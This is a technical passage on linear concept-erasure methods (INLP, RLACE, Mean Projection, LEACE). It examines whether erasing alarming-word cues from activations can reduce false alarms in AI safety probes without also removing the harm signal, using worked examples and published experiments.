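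In general, the best least-squares weights are (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, while the direction to remove is Xᵀy. The extra factor adjusts for correlations between the entries of the activation, which helps prediction but gives the wrong direction to delete. The two directions are the same only in special cases, such as when the entries are uncorrelated and vary equally. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that INLP is optimal for a different family of objectives, including one based on covariance with the label. For these objectives, the most predictive direction is also the best one to delete.

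Support vector machines, the classifiers mainly used with INLP, have a further problem. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) point out in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that these classifiers place their boundary according to the points at the edges of the two classes, so the interior points can be distributed in many ways without changing it. If the classes are perfectly separable, deleting the classifier's direction guarantees that a new linear classifier will make at least one mistake, but it may make very few.

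### Making the class averages equal

For a yes-or-no cue, let μ₁ be the average activation of prompts with the cue, μ₀ the average of those without it, and δ = μ₁ − μ₀. If a share p of the prompts contains the cue, the covariance between activation and label is p(1 − p)δ. This points in the same direction as δ, so the squared-loss solution removes that direction. Haghighatkhah and colleagues call this Mean Projection and recommend it as a replacement for INLP.

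Mean Projection also works for losses other than squared loss. An activation linearly guards a concept if no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess. *LEACE* proves that this holds exactly when all classes have the same average activation. The proof applies to every convex loss, including logistic loss and squared loss. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of several scores is never higher than the average of their losses.

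Suppose the two averages, μ₁ for prompts with the cue and μ₀ for prompts without it, are equal. A linear classifier with weights v and constant b then gives both classes the same average score, because v·μ₁ + b = v·μ₀ + b. Since the loss is convex, replacing each prompt's score with its class's average can't increase the loss. This replacement gives every prompt the same score, which amounts to a constant guess. So no linear classifier can have a lower loss than the best constant guess.

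If the averages differ, logistic regression can do better than a constant guess. At the best constant guess, with all weights at zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is −p(1 − p)δ. Since δ isn't zero, moving the weights slightly along δ lowers the loss.

For an erasure to succeed fully, P must therefore map δ, the difference between the class averages, to zero. An orthogonal projection that removes one unit direction u turns δ into δ − (u·δ)u, which is zero only if u points along δ. So if RLACE with k = 1 achieves linear guardedness, it must have removed the direction of δ. If the direction it removes is 5 degrees off, about 9 percent of δ's length remains.

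Mean Projection solves RLACE's game for the logistic loss, provided the classifier includes a constant term. Once the eraser has deleted δ, the classifier can do no better than give every example the same probability. If it does that, changing the projection doesn't change the loss, so neither player can improve. A developer who wants to erase one word cue therefore doesn't need RLACE's loop.

Whether a classifier does "better than a constant guess" depends on how its predictions are scored. *LEACE* uses convex losses, while Haghighatkhah and colleagues count mistakes, and the two measures can disagree when there are outliers. Suppose that nine of ten prompts with the cue sit at 0 on some axis and the tenth sits at 10, while all ten prompts without it sit at 1. Both averages are 1, so logistic regression can't achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. But a threshold at 0.5 classifies 19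 of the 20 prompts correctly. A check on the erasure should therefore include accuracy or AUROC for several linear classifiers, not just the loss of one.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues also propose a version that replaces the averages with Tukey medians, which outliers can't pull away from the bulk of the data. This version guarantees at least n/(D + 1) mistakes for classes of n prompts in D dimensions. With 4,000 prompts per class and 4,096 dimensions, the guaranteed minimum is one mistake. Computing the medians is also impractical in so many dimensions, and they recommend ordinary averages in practice.

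### LEACE

Mean Projection subtracts the activation's whole component along δ, including variation that has nothing to do with the cue. *LEACE* gives the linear eraser that removes the cue with the smallest mean squared change to the activations. For a single yes-or-no cue, its formula reduces to

r(x) = x − [w·(x − μ) / (w·δ)] δ, with w = Σ⁻¹δ

Here μ is the average activation over all prompts, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which describes how their entries vary together. If Σ has no inverse, for example when there are fewer prompts than dimensions, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse.

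The vector w has the same direction as the weights of the best least-squares classifier, so LEACE combines the two directions from the four-point example. It uses w to estimate how much of the cue an activation contains, then subtracts that amount along δ, the difference of the averages. Mean Projection uses δ for both steps, and one least-squares round of INLP uses w for both.

In the four-point example, LEACE calculates the second number minus the first and subtracts the result from the second number. The two upper points move to (1, 1) and the two lower ones to (−1, −1). The mean squared change is 1, compared with 2 for Mean Projection. LEACE can partly reconstruct the second number from the first because the two are correlated.

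LEACE uses an oblique projection, which moves each point onto a surface at a slant rather than at right angles to it. An orthogonal projection reaches the nearest point on a given surface, but LEACE can also use a different surface, because the cue is no longer linearly detectable as long as the projection sends δ to zero. The general formula rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, applies an orthogonal projection, and then undoes the rescaling.

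The smaller change matters when the edited activations go to something that won't be retrained, such as the later layers of a language model, but it matters much less for a retrained probe. LEACE and Mean Projection both move an activation only along δ, and each maps any two activations that differ only along δ to the same output. Each method's output can therefore be calculated from the other's, so both keep the same information. An unregularised linear probe can produce the same scores from either output, though regularisation, which penalises large weights, may still lead to slightly different probes.

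So LEACE does not preserve harm information that lies along δ. If the shift from harmful intent partly overlaps with the shift from alarming wording, a retrained probe loses the same information with either method.

### Using the cue label at run time

All of the methods so far estimate the cue from the activation. For a word cue this isn't necessary, because a program can search the prompt for the word. Another variant, Oracle LEACE, uses the actual label z, which is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it isn't. EleutherAI, a research organisation whose members helped develop LEACE, derives the formula for a yes-or-no label:

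x′ = x + (p − z)δ

If half of the prompts contain the cue, this subtracts half of δ from those prompts and adds half of δ to the others. The two groups then have the same average, and all the differences within each group stay the same.

This could help a safety probe considerably. Suppose all four combinations of wording and intent are equally common in the data, so that δ equals a, the shift from alarming wording. Mean Projection removes the part of b, the shift from harmful intent, that lies along a, while Oracle LEACE leaves b intact even if the two shifts point in nearly the same direction. But if harmful intent and alarming wording tend to occur together in the fitting data, δ also contains part of b, and both methods remove some of the difference in intent.

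With an existing linear probe, Oracle LEACE changes the score by (p − z)w·δ, where w now stands for the probe's weights. This is equivalent to keeping the original activations and setting the threshold w·δ higher for prompts that contain the word than for other prompts, so a developer can get the full effect with two thresholds.

The method is riskier for a probe that isn't linear. Because the edit depends on the label, it can add traces of the label to the activations. Suppose activations take only whole-number values along an axis, and the edit adds 0.3 when the cue is absent and subtracts 0.3 when it is present, so the digits after the decimal point reveal the label. EleutherAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on such edited data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. Ordinary LEACE can't add information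 about the cue, because it calculates its output from the activation alone.

### Applying the erasure to a probe

The first step for a safety probe is to label the cue in a set of prompts. A single label for "contains any alarming word" gives one direction, but erasing it equalises only the average activations of prompts with and without such a word. "Kill" and "bomb" could still shift activations differently, so a linear classifier could still detect each word. Labelling each word separately avoids this but removes up to one direction per word. P must then map the covariance between the activations and every label to zero.

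Next, the developer collects activations from the layer the probe uses and combines them across tokens in the same way as the probe. For one cue, the developer can then calculate the two averages and delete δ, or run RLACE with k = 1 and compare the result with δ.

The class averages will be exactly equal only for the prompts used in the fit. New prompts will have slightly different averages, and a small sample gives a noisy estimate of δ. The check should therefore use prompts that played no part in finding the direction, training new cue classifiers on the projected activations of some and testing them on the rest.

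The developer can now keep the probe's old weights, which requires no new data about harm, or train new ones. For an orthogonal projection P, the developer can replace the weights w with Pw once, and the probe then runs on the original activations with no extra computation. LEACE is also equivalent to a fixed change in the probe's weights and constant term.

However, setting the erased direction to zero can shift the probe's scores so that the old threshold no longer works. In the east–north example, the probe's score is 2 × east + north − 5. Setting east to zero gives north − 5, so the two harmless prompts score −5 and the two harmful ones −3. The probe now ranks the prompts correctly but flags none of them. If the projection instead sets east to 2, its average over the four prompts, the score becomes north − 1 and the old threshold of zero works again. LEACE preserves the average activation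 automatically. With Mean Projection or RLACE, the developer should subtract the average before projecting and add it back afterwards, or choose a new threshold.

Keeping the old weights shows how much the original probe relied on the deleted direction, because the change in each prompt's score is exactly that direction's contribution. If false alarms disappear without a similar loss of correct alarms, the cue was causing the false alarms. But the remaining weights may work poorly on their own. They were fitted together with the deleted component, perhaps to cancel noise in it, and they may give intent very little weight.

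A probe retrained on Px can rely more on intent, or on a remaining shortcut such as format. *LEACE* reports an experiment on predicting people's professions in which refitting the classifier after erasing gender recovered some accuracy but also brought back most of the gender gap that the erasure had removed. A developer who retrains should therefore compare the new probe with the one that kept its old weights, using prompts in which neither the cue nor the format predicts the label.

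## The case for erasure

Erasing a word cue deletes only one direction out of thousands, so it should stop a linear probe from reacting to the word "kill" while leaving nearly everything else intact, including whatever the model represents about harm.

The claim about the single direction is well supported because it follows from the mathematics of class averages. Only experiments can show whether deleting that direction spares the target concept, and the result may differ from one pair of concepts to another. The experiments so far have erased gender, grammatical properties and the correctness of answers, but not alarming words.

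### Gender in word vectors

The claim that one direction is enough goes back to the first tests of RLACE. Ravfogel and colleagues used GloVe vectors, an older representation that gives each word the same list of numbers in every context. A linear support vector machine could perfectly separate words labeled male-biased from those labeled female-biased. After RLACE removed one direction, accuracy fell to almost 50 percent, the level expected from guessing, and removing more directions made no further difference. With INLP, accuracy was still above that level after 20 directions were removed. An even older method, which looks for the main directions among differences such as "she" minus "he", hardly lowered accuracy after removing ten.

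This contradicted the belief, drawn from work on INLP, that gender must occupy several directions. The later proof in *LEACE* covers any yes-or-no label, so the result is weaker evidence about gender than it first seemed. Beyond the proof, the experiment shows that a direction found on one set of words also works on words that weren't used to find it.

To check for damage, Ravfogel and colleagues used SimLex-999, which compares the similarity of word vectors with human ratings of how similar the words are. The correlation with the human ratings fell from 0.399 to 0.392. This small drop is reassuring about general damage, but deleting one direction out of 300 would rarely show up in such a test, since most word pairs have little to do with gender. For a safety probe, a particular neighbouring concept has to survive the erasure, and we can't tell whether it does from an average over word pairs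 unrelated to that concept.

They also measured something closer to the purpose of the erasure. The Word Embedding Association Test checks, for example, whether words for science lie closer to male names than words for art do. The strength of this association fell from 1.63 to 0.77, and two similar associations also fell by about half. One round of INLP reduced them by only about a third. So RLACE did better than its rival, but about half of each association survived in vectors from which no linear classifier could predict gender. (Nonlinear classifiers still could, with more than 90 percent accuracy.)

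Ravfogel and colleagues also tried the method on photographs of faces, where the effect of a projection is visible. They shrank each photograph to 50 by 50 grey pixels, treated the 2,500 brightness values as the activation, and erased attributes such as glasses, smiles and beards. Erasing one direction per attribute was again enough to bring a linear classifier's accuracy to within one percentage point of always guessing the more common answer. The projection for glasses put a dark smudge resembling sunglasses on every face, and the projection for smiles blurred the area around the mouth.

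As the sunglasses example shows, erasure can make two groups alike without making either look like the group that lacked the attribute. Likewise, after erasure, a prompt containing "kill" won't necessarily have the activation it would have had if the user had written "stop".

### Gender and profession in biographies

The test that most resembles the safety case uses short biographies from the web, labelled with each person's gender and profession. Gender stands in for the word cue and profession for harm. Some professions have a much larger share of women than others, so a classifier can use gender as a shortcut for predicting profession.

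Ravfogel and colleagues represented each biography by one activation from the last layer of BERT, an early language model. They erased gender and trained a new linear classifier to predict profession from what remained.

| Erasure | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Gender gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.32% | 79.14% | 0.145 |
| RLACE, 1 direction | 52.48% | 78.86% | 0.109 |
| RLACE, 100 directions | 52.77% | 77.28% | 0.102 |
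| INLP, 1 direction | 98.98% | 79.09% | 0.137 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.21% | 71.94% | 0.099 |
| Always guessing the most common answer | 53.52% | 30.0% | – |

The second row is the best evidence for erasure. Gender was almost perfectly predictable before RLACE, but afterward predictions were slightly less accurate than a constant guess. The profession classifier lost 0.28 percentage points of accuracy. INLP had to remove about 100 directions to hide gender equally well, which lowered profession accuracy by seven points.

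In a version of BERT fine-tuned (trained further) to predict professions, accuracy fell even less, from 85.12 to 85.09 percent. Ravfogel and colleagues compared projection with adversarial training, a common way to remove a concept by training the whole model against a classifier that tries to detect it. By the end of training, that classifier did little better than chance. But new classifiers recovered gender with about 99 percent accuracy, so the training had worked only against the classifier it used. Projection also works against new linear classifiers.

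This result may not carry over to harmful requests. A biography contains separate evidence for gender and profession. In "She treats patients at a clinic in Leeds", the pronoun indicates the gender and the rest of the sentence indicates the profession. In "How can I kill a person?", the cue word "kill" is also part of what makes the request harmful. The cue and the harmfulness are therefore probably more entangled in the activation than gender and profession are, though nobody has measured by how much.

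The other problem is that the test biographies came from the same collection as the training biographies, so the correlation between gender and profession held in both. Accuracy on such data is weak evidence of accuracy in cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as the Python question.

The last column of the table is more relevant to a developer. For each profession, it compares the share of men whom the classifier identifies correctly with the share of women, and it combines these differences into one number. This gap fell from 0.145 to 0.109, a reduction of a quarter. In the fine-tuned model it fell from 0.123 to 0.117, a change smaller than the variation between runs. For a safety probe, the equivalent would be the difference in error rates between prompts with and without alarming words, among prompts with the same intent.

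This is disappointing next to the collapse in gender accuracy, but the two numbers measure different things. Erasure equalises the average activations of women and men across the whole dataset, while the gap compares women and men within one profession, where those averages can still differ. Ravfogel and colleagues say that the link between predicting gender and the gap "is not clear cut".

*LEACE* repeats the experiment with its own eraser and shows how much the result depends on retraining the profession classifier. Apparently, with the classifier fitted before erasure, the gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 and accuracy fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. With a classifier refitted to the erased activations, accuracy was 78.1 percent, but the gap was 0.158. The two papers start from different gaps, so only the proportions are comparable. Erasure with LEACE cut the gap by 58 percent with the old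 classifier but by only 20 percent with a new one, compared with 25 percent for a new classifier after RLACE.

The proposal for safety probes includes retraining, so the less impressive figures are the relevant ones. For example, a probe might flag 60 percent of harmless prompts that contain alarming words and 10 percent of other harmless prompts. If erasure and retraining shrank that gap by a quarter and the second rate stayed at 10 percent, the probe would still flag about 48 percent of the harmless prompts with alarming words. This is only an illustration, since word cues may not behave like gender.

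### Grammar, and the price of a small deletion

The main task in the biographies did not require the erased concept, but experiments on grammar show the effect of erasing a concept that the main task does require. These experiments use amnesic probing, which tests whether a model uses a property. The researcher erases the property from the model's activations at one layer, runs the remaining layers, and checks whether the model's predictions get worse.

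Elazar and colleagues, who introduced the technique in 2021, erased properties with INLP. *LEACE* repeats their experiment on parts of speech in BERT. There are 18 categories, so erasing one direction isn't enough, but LEACE needed to erase only 17. INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions over 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than a constant guess. The choice of eraser also changed which layer seemed to rely on parts of speech most. INLP did the most damage at the sixth layer, while the damage from LEACE was mild until the eighth layer and greatest at the eleventh.

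Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) make a fuller comparison in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, though they did not test RLACE. They erased three properties from BERT: a word's grammatical relation to other words, its part of speech in 45 fine categories, and the same in 12 coarse ones. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. With nothing erased, BERT predicted 94.1 percent of words correctly, which is high because in this setting the model could see the word it had to predict.

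| Eraser | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INLP | 8.7% (random: 4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean Projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

The figures in brackets are the most encouraging for the repair. Mean Projection and LEACE removed between 12 and 45 directions, and deleting that many at random reduced performance by less than half a percentage point. Activations can evidently lose some directions with little effect, so deleting one of 4,096 should barely affect performance unless that direction carries something the task needs. INLP removed between 240 and 779 directions and did a lot of collateral damage, although for two of the three properties, deleting the same number at random did even more.

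Mean Projection and LEACE removed few directions, but word prediction scores still fell by 4 to 29 points because BERT uses grammar to predict words. The loss depends on how much the task relied on the deleted directions, so deleting only a few doesn't guarantee a small loss.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then checked that the losses came from the missing grammar by giving the model the correct grammatical labels along with the erased activations. Accuracy rose to almost 97 percent for all three properties after Mean Projection or LEACE, but only to 87 percent for grammatical relations after INLP. These figures aren't directly comparable with the original 94.1 percent, because adding the labels required changing the model's output layer. Still, the labels could make up for nearly everything the more precise erasers had removed, whereas INLP had also destroyed information that the labels couldn't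 replace.

These results come from single runs on one old model, and the erasure wasn't perfect. Before the erasure, a linear classifier correctly identified the grammatical relation of about 75 percent of words. After Mean Projection or LEACE, it still identified 14.3 percent, compared with the 11.4 percent it would get by always guessing the most common relation.

*LEACE* also reports a harsher test, which erased part-of-speech information at every layer of larger language models and measured how badly they then predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better). LLaMA-7B's score rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, an older eraser that removes the same kind of direction but doesn't adjust for correlations between the entries of the activation. Random deletions of the same size left the score at 0.69. *LEACE* concludes that SAL does more collateral damage than its own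 method.

Even the surgical method did serious harm in some models. Pythia-12B's score rose from 0.62 to 3.20 (lower is better), which is worse than the 2.66 that a predictor would get by using only token frequencies and ignoring context. Losing some grammatical information wouldn't explain a score that bad, so the edits must be disrupting the model's later layers. The repair for safety probes avoids this danger because it edits only the probe's copy of the activations.

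### Correctness in newer models

BERT and GloVe are old, and a safety probe would read the activations of a much larger model. *The Confidence Manifold* comes closest to testing RLACE on such a model, applying it to GPT-2 and to models with up to 7 billion parameters. The data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, each paired with correct and incorrect answers. Like many safety probes, the classifier read the last token's activation at a single layer.

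RLACE lowered the classifier's AUROC to about 0.5 in all five models by removing one direction. INLP was again much less effective. After 32 rounds, AUROC was still 0.58 in GPT-2 and 0.72 to 0.75 in the three larger instruction-tuned models. The erasure experiment used only one random seed.

*The Confidence Manifold* describes RLACE as removing the correctness signal while preserving other information, but the paper measures only correctness after the erasure. It doesn't test whether a classifier could still predict the question's topic, the model's fluency or anything else from the projected activations.

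Success with one direction also doesn't mean that the model stores correctness in one dimension. The paper notes that erasure would succeed with one direction whether the underlying mechanism had one dimension or eight. Its own estimate, from a different method, is up to five dimensions. Similarly, if removing one direction makes alarming language undetectable to linear classifiers, this doesn't prove that the model has a single "alarming words" axis.

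The direction also depended heavily on the dataset, which is more worrying for a developer. The correctness direction from TruthfulQA was almost perpendicular to the one from HaluEval, where each answer comes with a passage of text. In every model tested, a probe trained on TruthfulQA scored below 0.5 on HaluEval, meaning it tended to rank incorrect answers above correct ones, while probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.98 or more.

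*The Confidence Manifold* didn't test whether an erasure fitted to one dataset works on another. But removing one direction has almost no effect on a perpendicular one, so erasing the TruthfulQA direction would probably have left the HaluEval signal intact. If the word "kill" likewise shifts activations one way in short questions and another way in long conversations, an eraser fitted to XSTest would fail on the conversations. In the instruction-tuned models, the correctness probes transferred better when trained on several datasets together, so it seems sensible to fit an eraser to varied prompts too.

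### What a developer can expect for a word cue

There is no reason to think a word cue would be harder to erase linearly than gender or correctness was. A developer can reasonably expect that erasing one direction will reduce linear detection of the word to near chance on new prompts similar to those used for the fit.

The loss in harm detection is much harder to predict. Erasing gender lowered the profession classifier's score by 0.3 points, while erasing fine-grained parts of speech lowered BERT's word prediction score by as much as 29. The loss depends on how much the main task used the erased information. For harmful intent, it could fall anywhere in this range and could vary by word. "Kill" appears in many harmless technical questions, whereas a term such as "nerve agent" has fewer innocent uses, so erasing it may remove more of the harm signal.

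The evidence therefore justifies trying erasure, which takes little compute, but not assuming that it works. The grammar experiments suggest deleting a random direction as a control, to see whether harm detection falls by as much as it does when the cue direction is deleted. If it does, the loss isn't specific to the cue.

The other is to add the cue label back as an extra input to the retrained probe. If detection returns to its original level, the erasure removed only the word cue, which the probe had been using as a shortcut. If detection stays low, the deleted direction also carried information about harm that the cue label can't replace.

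## When word cues and harm occur together

Erasing a word cue deletes the direction that distinguishes, on average, prompts with the cue from prompts without it. If most prompts that contain "kill" are harmful and most others are harmless, the two groups differ in harm as well as in wording, so the deleted direction mixes the two. This is the main objection to the proposal, and it applies even if the model represents wording and harm in perpendicular directions, because the mixing comes from the data used to fit the eraser.

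### A worked example

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. The first is z plus noise, where z is +1 for prompts with the cue and −1 for prompts without it. The second is y plus noise, where y is +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. Both noise terms have a standard deviation of 0.5. Half the prompts contain the cue, half are harmful, and the correlation between z and y is r.

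Prompts with and without the cue differ by 2 in their average first number and by 2r in their average second number, so the difference between the class averages points along (1, r). Linear guardedness requires equal class averages, so any projection that achieves it must delete this direction. The only direction left is (−r, 1). A prompt's average position along it is

(y − rz) / √(1 + r²)

The table shows the result for r = 0.8, where cue and harm go together in 90 percent of the prompts. The "before" column gives the accuracy of a mean-difference probe trained on the same data without erasure.

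| Prompt | Share of data | Score after erasure | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, with the cue ("How can I kill a person?") | 45% | 0.16 | 99.8% | 62% |
| Harmful, without the cue | 5% | 1.41 | 62% | 99.8% |
| Harmless, with the cue (the Python question) | 5% | −1.41 | 62% | 99.8% |
| Harmless, without the cue | 45% | −0.16 | 99.8% | 62% |

After erasure, the probe classifies the Python question correctly, but it misses 38 percent of the most blatant harmful requests and flags 38 percent of the harmless prompts that contain no alarming word. Accuracy over the whole dataset falls from 96 to 66 percent. An alarming word used to raise the probe's harm score and now lowers it.

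The erasure nevertheless works as intended. Nine in ten prompts with the cue score 0.16 on average and the other tenth score −1.41, so the group averages zero. Prompts without the cue also average zero, so no linear classifier can detect the cue. The eraser lowers the score of every prompt with the cue by just enough to cancel the extra harm in that group.

A developer could easily miss the damage by testing only on harmless prompts with alarming words and harmful prompts without them, because accuracy on those prompts would rise from 62 to 99.8 percent. So it's important to report accuracy separately for all four combinations of harm and alarming words.

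The damage grows with r. At r = 0, the eraser deletes only the first axis and leaves harm untouched. A probe is then right 97.7 percent of the time in every group. Accuracy on the common pairings drops to 81 percent at r = 0.5 and to 53 percent at r = 0.95. At r = 1, y − z is zero for every prompt, so only noise remains.

The mean-difference probe also overstates the benefit of erasure, because it relies heavily on the cue. A least-squares probe trained on the same data at r = 0.8 classifies 99.4 percent of the common pairings and 90 percent of the rare ones correctly. Erasure raises that probe's accuracy by 10 points on the rare pairings and lowers it by 37 on the common ones.

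### More dimensions don't solve the problem

If wording and intent simply add together in the activations, a retrained probe can't separate harm from the cue, even though real activations have thousands of dimensions.

As before, let a be the shift in activation from alarming wording and b the shift from harmful intent. Let c be 1 if a prompt contains the cue and 0 if it doesn't, and let h be 1 if the prompt is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Measured from the average mild, harmless prompt, the average activation of each group is ca + hb. Now let d be the share of harmful prompts among those with the cue, minus the share among those without it. The difference between the class averages is then

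δ = a + db

An erasure P that maps δ to zero must satisfy Pa = −dPb. The average activation of each group after erasure is therefore

(h − dc)Pb

All four group averages lie on a single line, however many dimensions the activation has. Retraining the probe can change the scale and the threshold, but its average score will always combine the effects of harm and the cue in the same proportion.

The value of d can be large even for a rare word. Suppose "kill" appears in 5 percent of harmful prompts and 0.1 percent of harmless ones, and the dataset contains equal numbers of both. About 98 percent of the prompts with "kill" are then harmful, compared with 49 percent of the rest, so d is 0.49. On a scale where mild, harmless prompts sit at 0 and harmful prompts without the word at 1, a harmful prompt with "kill" ends up at 0.51, barely above a threshold placed halfway.

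Real models may not follow this additive pattern. If "kill" shifts the activation differently in a question about murder than in one about Python, a probe could also use that difference to tell the groups apart.

The derivation also shows a weakness in checking an erasure by adding the cue label back as an input and seeing whether detection recovers. In the worked example, a probe retrained with the label reaches 97 percent accuracy on the original mix of prompts, close to its accuracy before erasure. The probe can use the label to cancel the penalty on the cue, but also to use the cue as a shortcut again. A full recovery therefore doesn't prove that the erasure left the information about harm intact.

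### Fitting the eraser to balanced data

The eraser and the probe can use different data. If the developer fits the eraser to prompts in which all four combinations of cue and harm are equally common, then d is 0 and δ equals a. In the worked example, the eraser then deletes only the first axis. The developer can still train the probe on the original data, where r is 0.8, because the probe can no longer use the cue. The probe then classifies 97.7 percent of prompts correctly in every group.

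The four groups don't need equal numbers of prompts, because the developer can weight them equally instead. This means calculating the difference between prompts with and without the cue separately for harmful and harmless prompts, then averaging the two results. But each group needs enough examples for a reliable average, and the prompts need harm labels as well as cue labels. Someone also has to collect harmful requests that avoid the alarming words.

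The eraser can also be trained on harmless prompts alone. This is enough if the effects of wording and intent add up, because the difference between harmless prompts with and without the cue is then already a. But if the word has a different effect in harmful prompts, this eraser would leave part of the cue in them.

Prompts balanced for cue and harm can still differ in other ways. If all the harmless prompts with "kill" are about programming, the difference between the averages will include programming. A developer can avoid this by changing only the word, for example from "kill" to "stop". Terms with few harmless uses, such as "nerve agent", are hard to balance, and replacing one may change what the user is asking for.

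The developer also needs to check the erasure on balanced data. After the balanced erasure in the example, a classifier can still predict the cue with 88 percent accuracy on the original data by detecting harm, but its accuracy on balanced data is 50 percent. A developer who saw only the 88 percent figure might conclude that the erasure had failed and delete more directions, including the one for harm.

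Balanced data removes the overlap that comes from the dataset, but a and b may still overlap in the model's representations. If they are 60 degrees apart instead of 90, deleting a shortens b by 13 percent and lowers accuracy in the example from 97.7 to 96 percent. At 30 degrees, accuracy falls to 84 percent.

Balanced data also makes erasure less necessary. A mean-difference probe trained directly on the balanced prompts in the example would give the cue no weight, even without erasure. Erasure is therefore useful mainly when the balanced set is large enough to find the cue but too small or too narrow to train the whole probe.

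### Evidence from negation words

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) study this problem for INLP in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* and prove that its classifier for the unwanted concept can use features of the main task. Their proof assumes that separate parts of the activation encode the two concepts and that the unwanted concept's own features predict its label perfectly, so the main-task features aren't needed.

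To see why, suppose each prompt is represented by two numbers, the first encoding the cue and the second encoding harm. The common pairings are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the rare ones are at (3, −1) and (−3, 1). A classifier can detect the cue perfectly from the sign of the first number, with the closest points at a distance of 1 from its boundary. Adding the two numbers and using the sign of the sum also works perfectly, but increases that distance to 1.41. A support vector machine maximizes this distance, so it gives harm as much weight as the cue. Deleting the direction it finds moves both common points to (0, 0), making the harmful prompt indistinguishable from the harmless one.

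According to the theorem, the first round of INLP then damages the main-task features in a way that later rounds can't undo, and enough rounds can destroy the information entirely. This argument doesn't apply directly to Mean Projection, which depends on class averages rather than the points nearest a boundary. If the four points above are equally common, the averages differ only along the first axis, so Mean Projection leaves the harm feature unchanged. It damages that feature only when the cue and harm are correlated.

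The experiments include a word cue much like the one in the proposal. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the main task was to decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first. Words such as "nobody", "never" and "nothing" often appear in contradictions, so a model can use them as a shortcut. Kumar and colleagues first trained a classifier only on examples without negation words, so it couldn't learn the shortcut. They then used INLP to erase negation. Since the classifier didn't use negation, a good eraser should have left its accuracy unchanged.

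They varied how often the two labels agreed in the data used for the erasure. The classifier kept its accuracy when the labels were uncorrelated, but its accuracy fell to chance at every other level of agreement they tried. In two Twitter datasets, where they erased the author's gender or race, accuracy fell below 60 percent.

The negation classifiers scored about 50 percent on uncorrelated data, which suggests that the activations contained little information about negation, though each classifier was trained for only one pass through the data and may have missed a weaker signal. On correlated data, their accuracy rose with the correlation because they were detecting contradictions. A developer who trains a classifier to detect "kill" could likewise take high accuracy as proof that it has found the word, when it is actually detecting harm.

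Stopping INLP early didn't help either. In an artificial dataset, the task was to detect number words, and the unwanted concept was sentence length. When the two labels agreed in 80 percent of examples, accuracy began to drop after about seven rounds. By then, changing the sentence length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percent, more than before the erasure. Longer runs reduced accuracy to chance even when the labels were uncorrelated. Kumar and colleagues saw a similar drop when they retrained the task classifier after every round.

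They did not test RLACE, and only conjecture that other methods based on such classifiers fail in similar ways. For a single word cue, RLACE or Mean Projection should do less damage, because they delete one direction instead of about twenty. A general language model's activations also probably encode the word "kill" clearly, whereas the fine-tuned MultiNLI activations may not have encoded negation clearly. But the effect of correlation still applies, because it follows from the class averages.

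Kumar and colleagues also propose a "spuriousness score" for checking the result. It compares a classifier's accuracy on the rare pairings with that of a clean classifier that doesn't use the unwanted concept:

score = |1 − accuracy on rare pairings / clean accuracy on rare pairings|

In the worked example, erasure lowers this score from 0.36 to 0.02, a near-perfect result on this measure, but the score excludes the common pairings, where accuracy has fallen to 62 percent. Their other suggested check would reveal this failure, because it applies the eraser to a clean classifier and tests whether that classifier gets worse.

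### A safety dataset with no signal left

The closest published case involving safety comes from *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026), a set of tests for methods that use a model's internal state to guide decisions. An early version included a task to distinguish unsafe, actionable help from harmless discussion of the same security topic. A linear classifier on the activations solved the task, but so did a classifier that used only word frequencies, and both succeeded even on a family of topics held out from training.

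Removing the lexical directions then removed the safety signal "by construction", and Erramilli dropped the task. He gives no figures and the dataset was small, so the case illustrates the problem more than it measures it. The case corresponds to r = 1 in the worked example. The experiment couldn't show whether the model also represented harm separately from the words, and Erramilli notes that adding more examples with the same lexical structure wouldn't have fixed this.

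Ordinary safety datasets may be nearly as bad, since word counts alone could separate most of the collections that Wang and colleagues used. No single word can separate them, so erasing "kill" alone may be fairly safe. The risk grows as a developer erases more words, because together they predict the harm label more accurately.

Before fitting an eraser, the developer can train a classifier to predict harm using only the presence or absence of the words to be erased. If the classifier is nearly perfect, an eraser fitted to that dataset will also remove most of the harm signal.

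For later tasks, Erramilli added a text-only baseline and kept the requested action the same while changing whether the user had authorisation for it. A similar design for harmful requests would keep the alarming word and change what the user wants to do.

### Limits on any eraser

A more sophisticated eraser can't fully avoid this conflict. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) calculates how much information, in bits, can survive if the erased activations reveal nothing about a concept, even to a nonlinear classifier. The entropy H of a variable is the uncertainty about its value, and the mutual information I between two variables is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other.

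Let X be the original activation, X′ the erased one and A the concept. Perfect erasure means I(X′; A) = 0. The paper shows that in this case

I(X′; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the activation that remains once the concept is known. The result holds if the number of possible activations is finite and no activation occurs both with and without the concept. Then H(X | A) equals H(X) − H(A), so perfect erasure must remove at least H(A) bits of information about the activation. For a yes-or-no cue, this minimum loss is at most one bit.

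One bit sounds negligible, but it could be the bit that says whether a request is harmful. The same kind of argument gives a limit for harm:

I(X′; harm) ≤ I(X′; cue) + I(X′; harm | cue) ≤ H(harm | cue)

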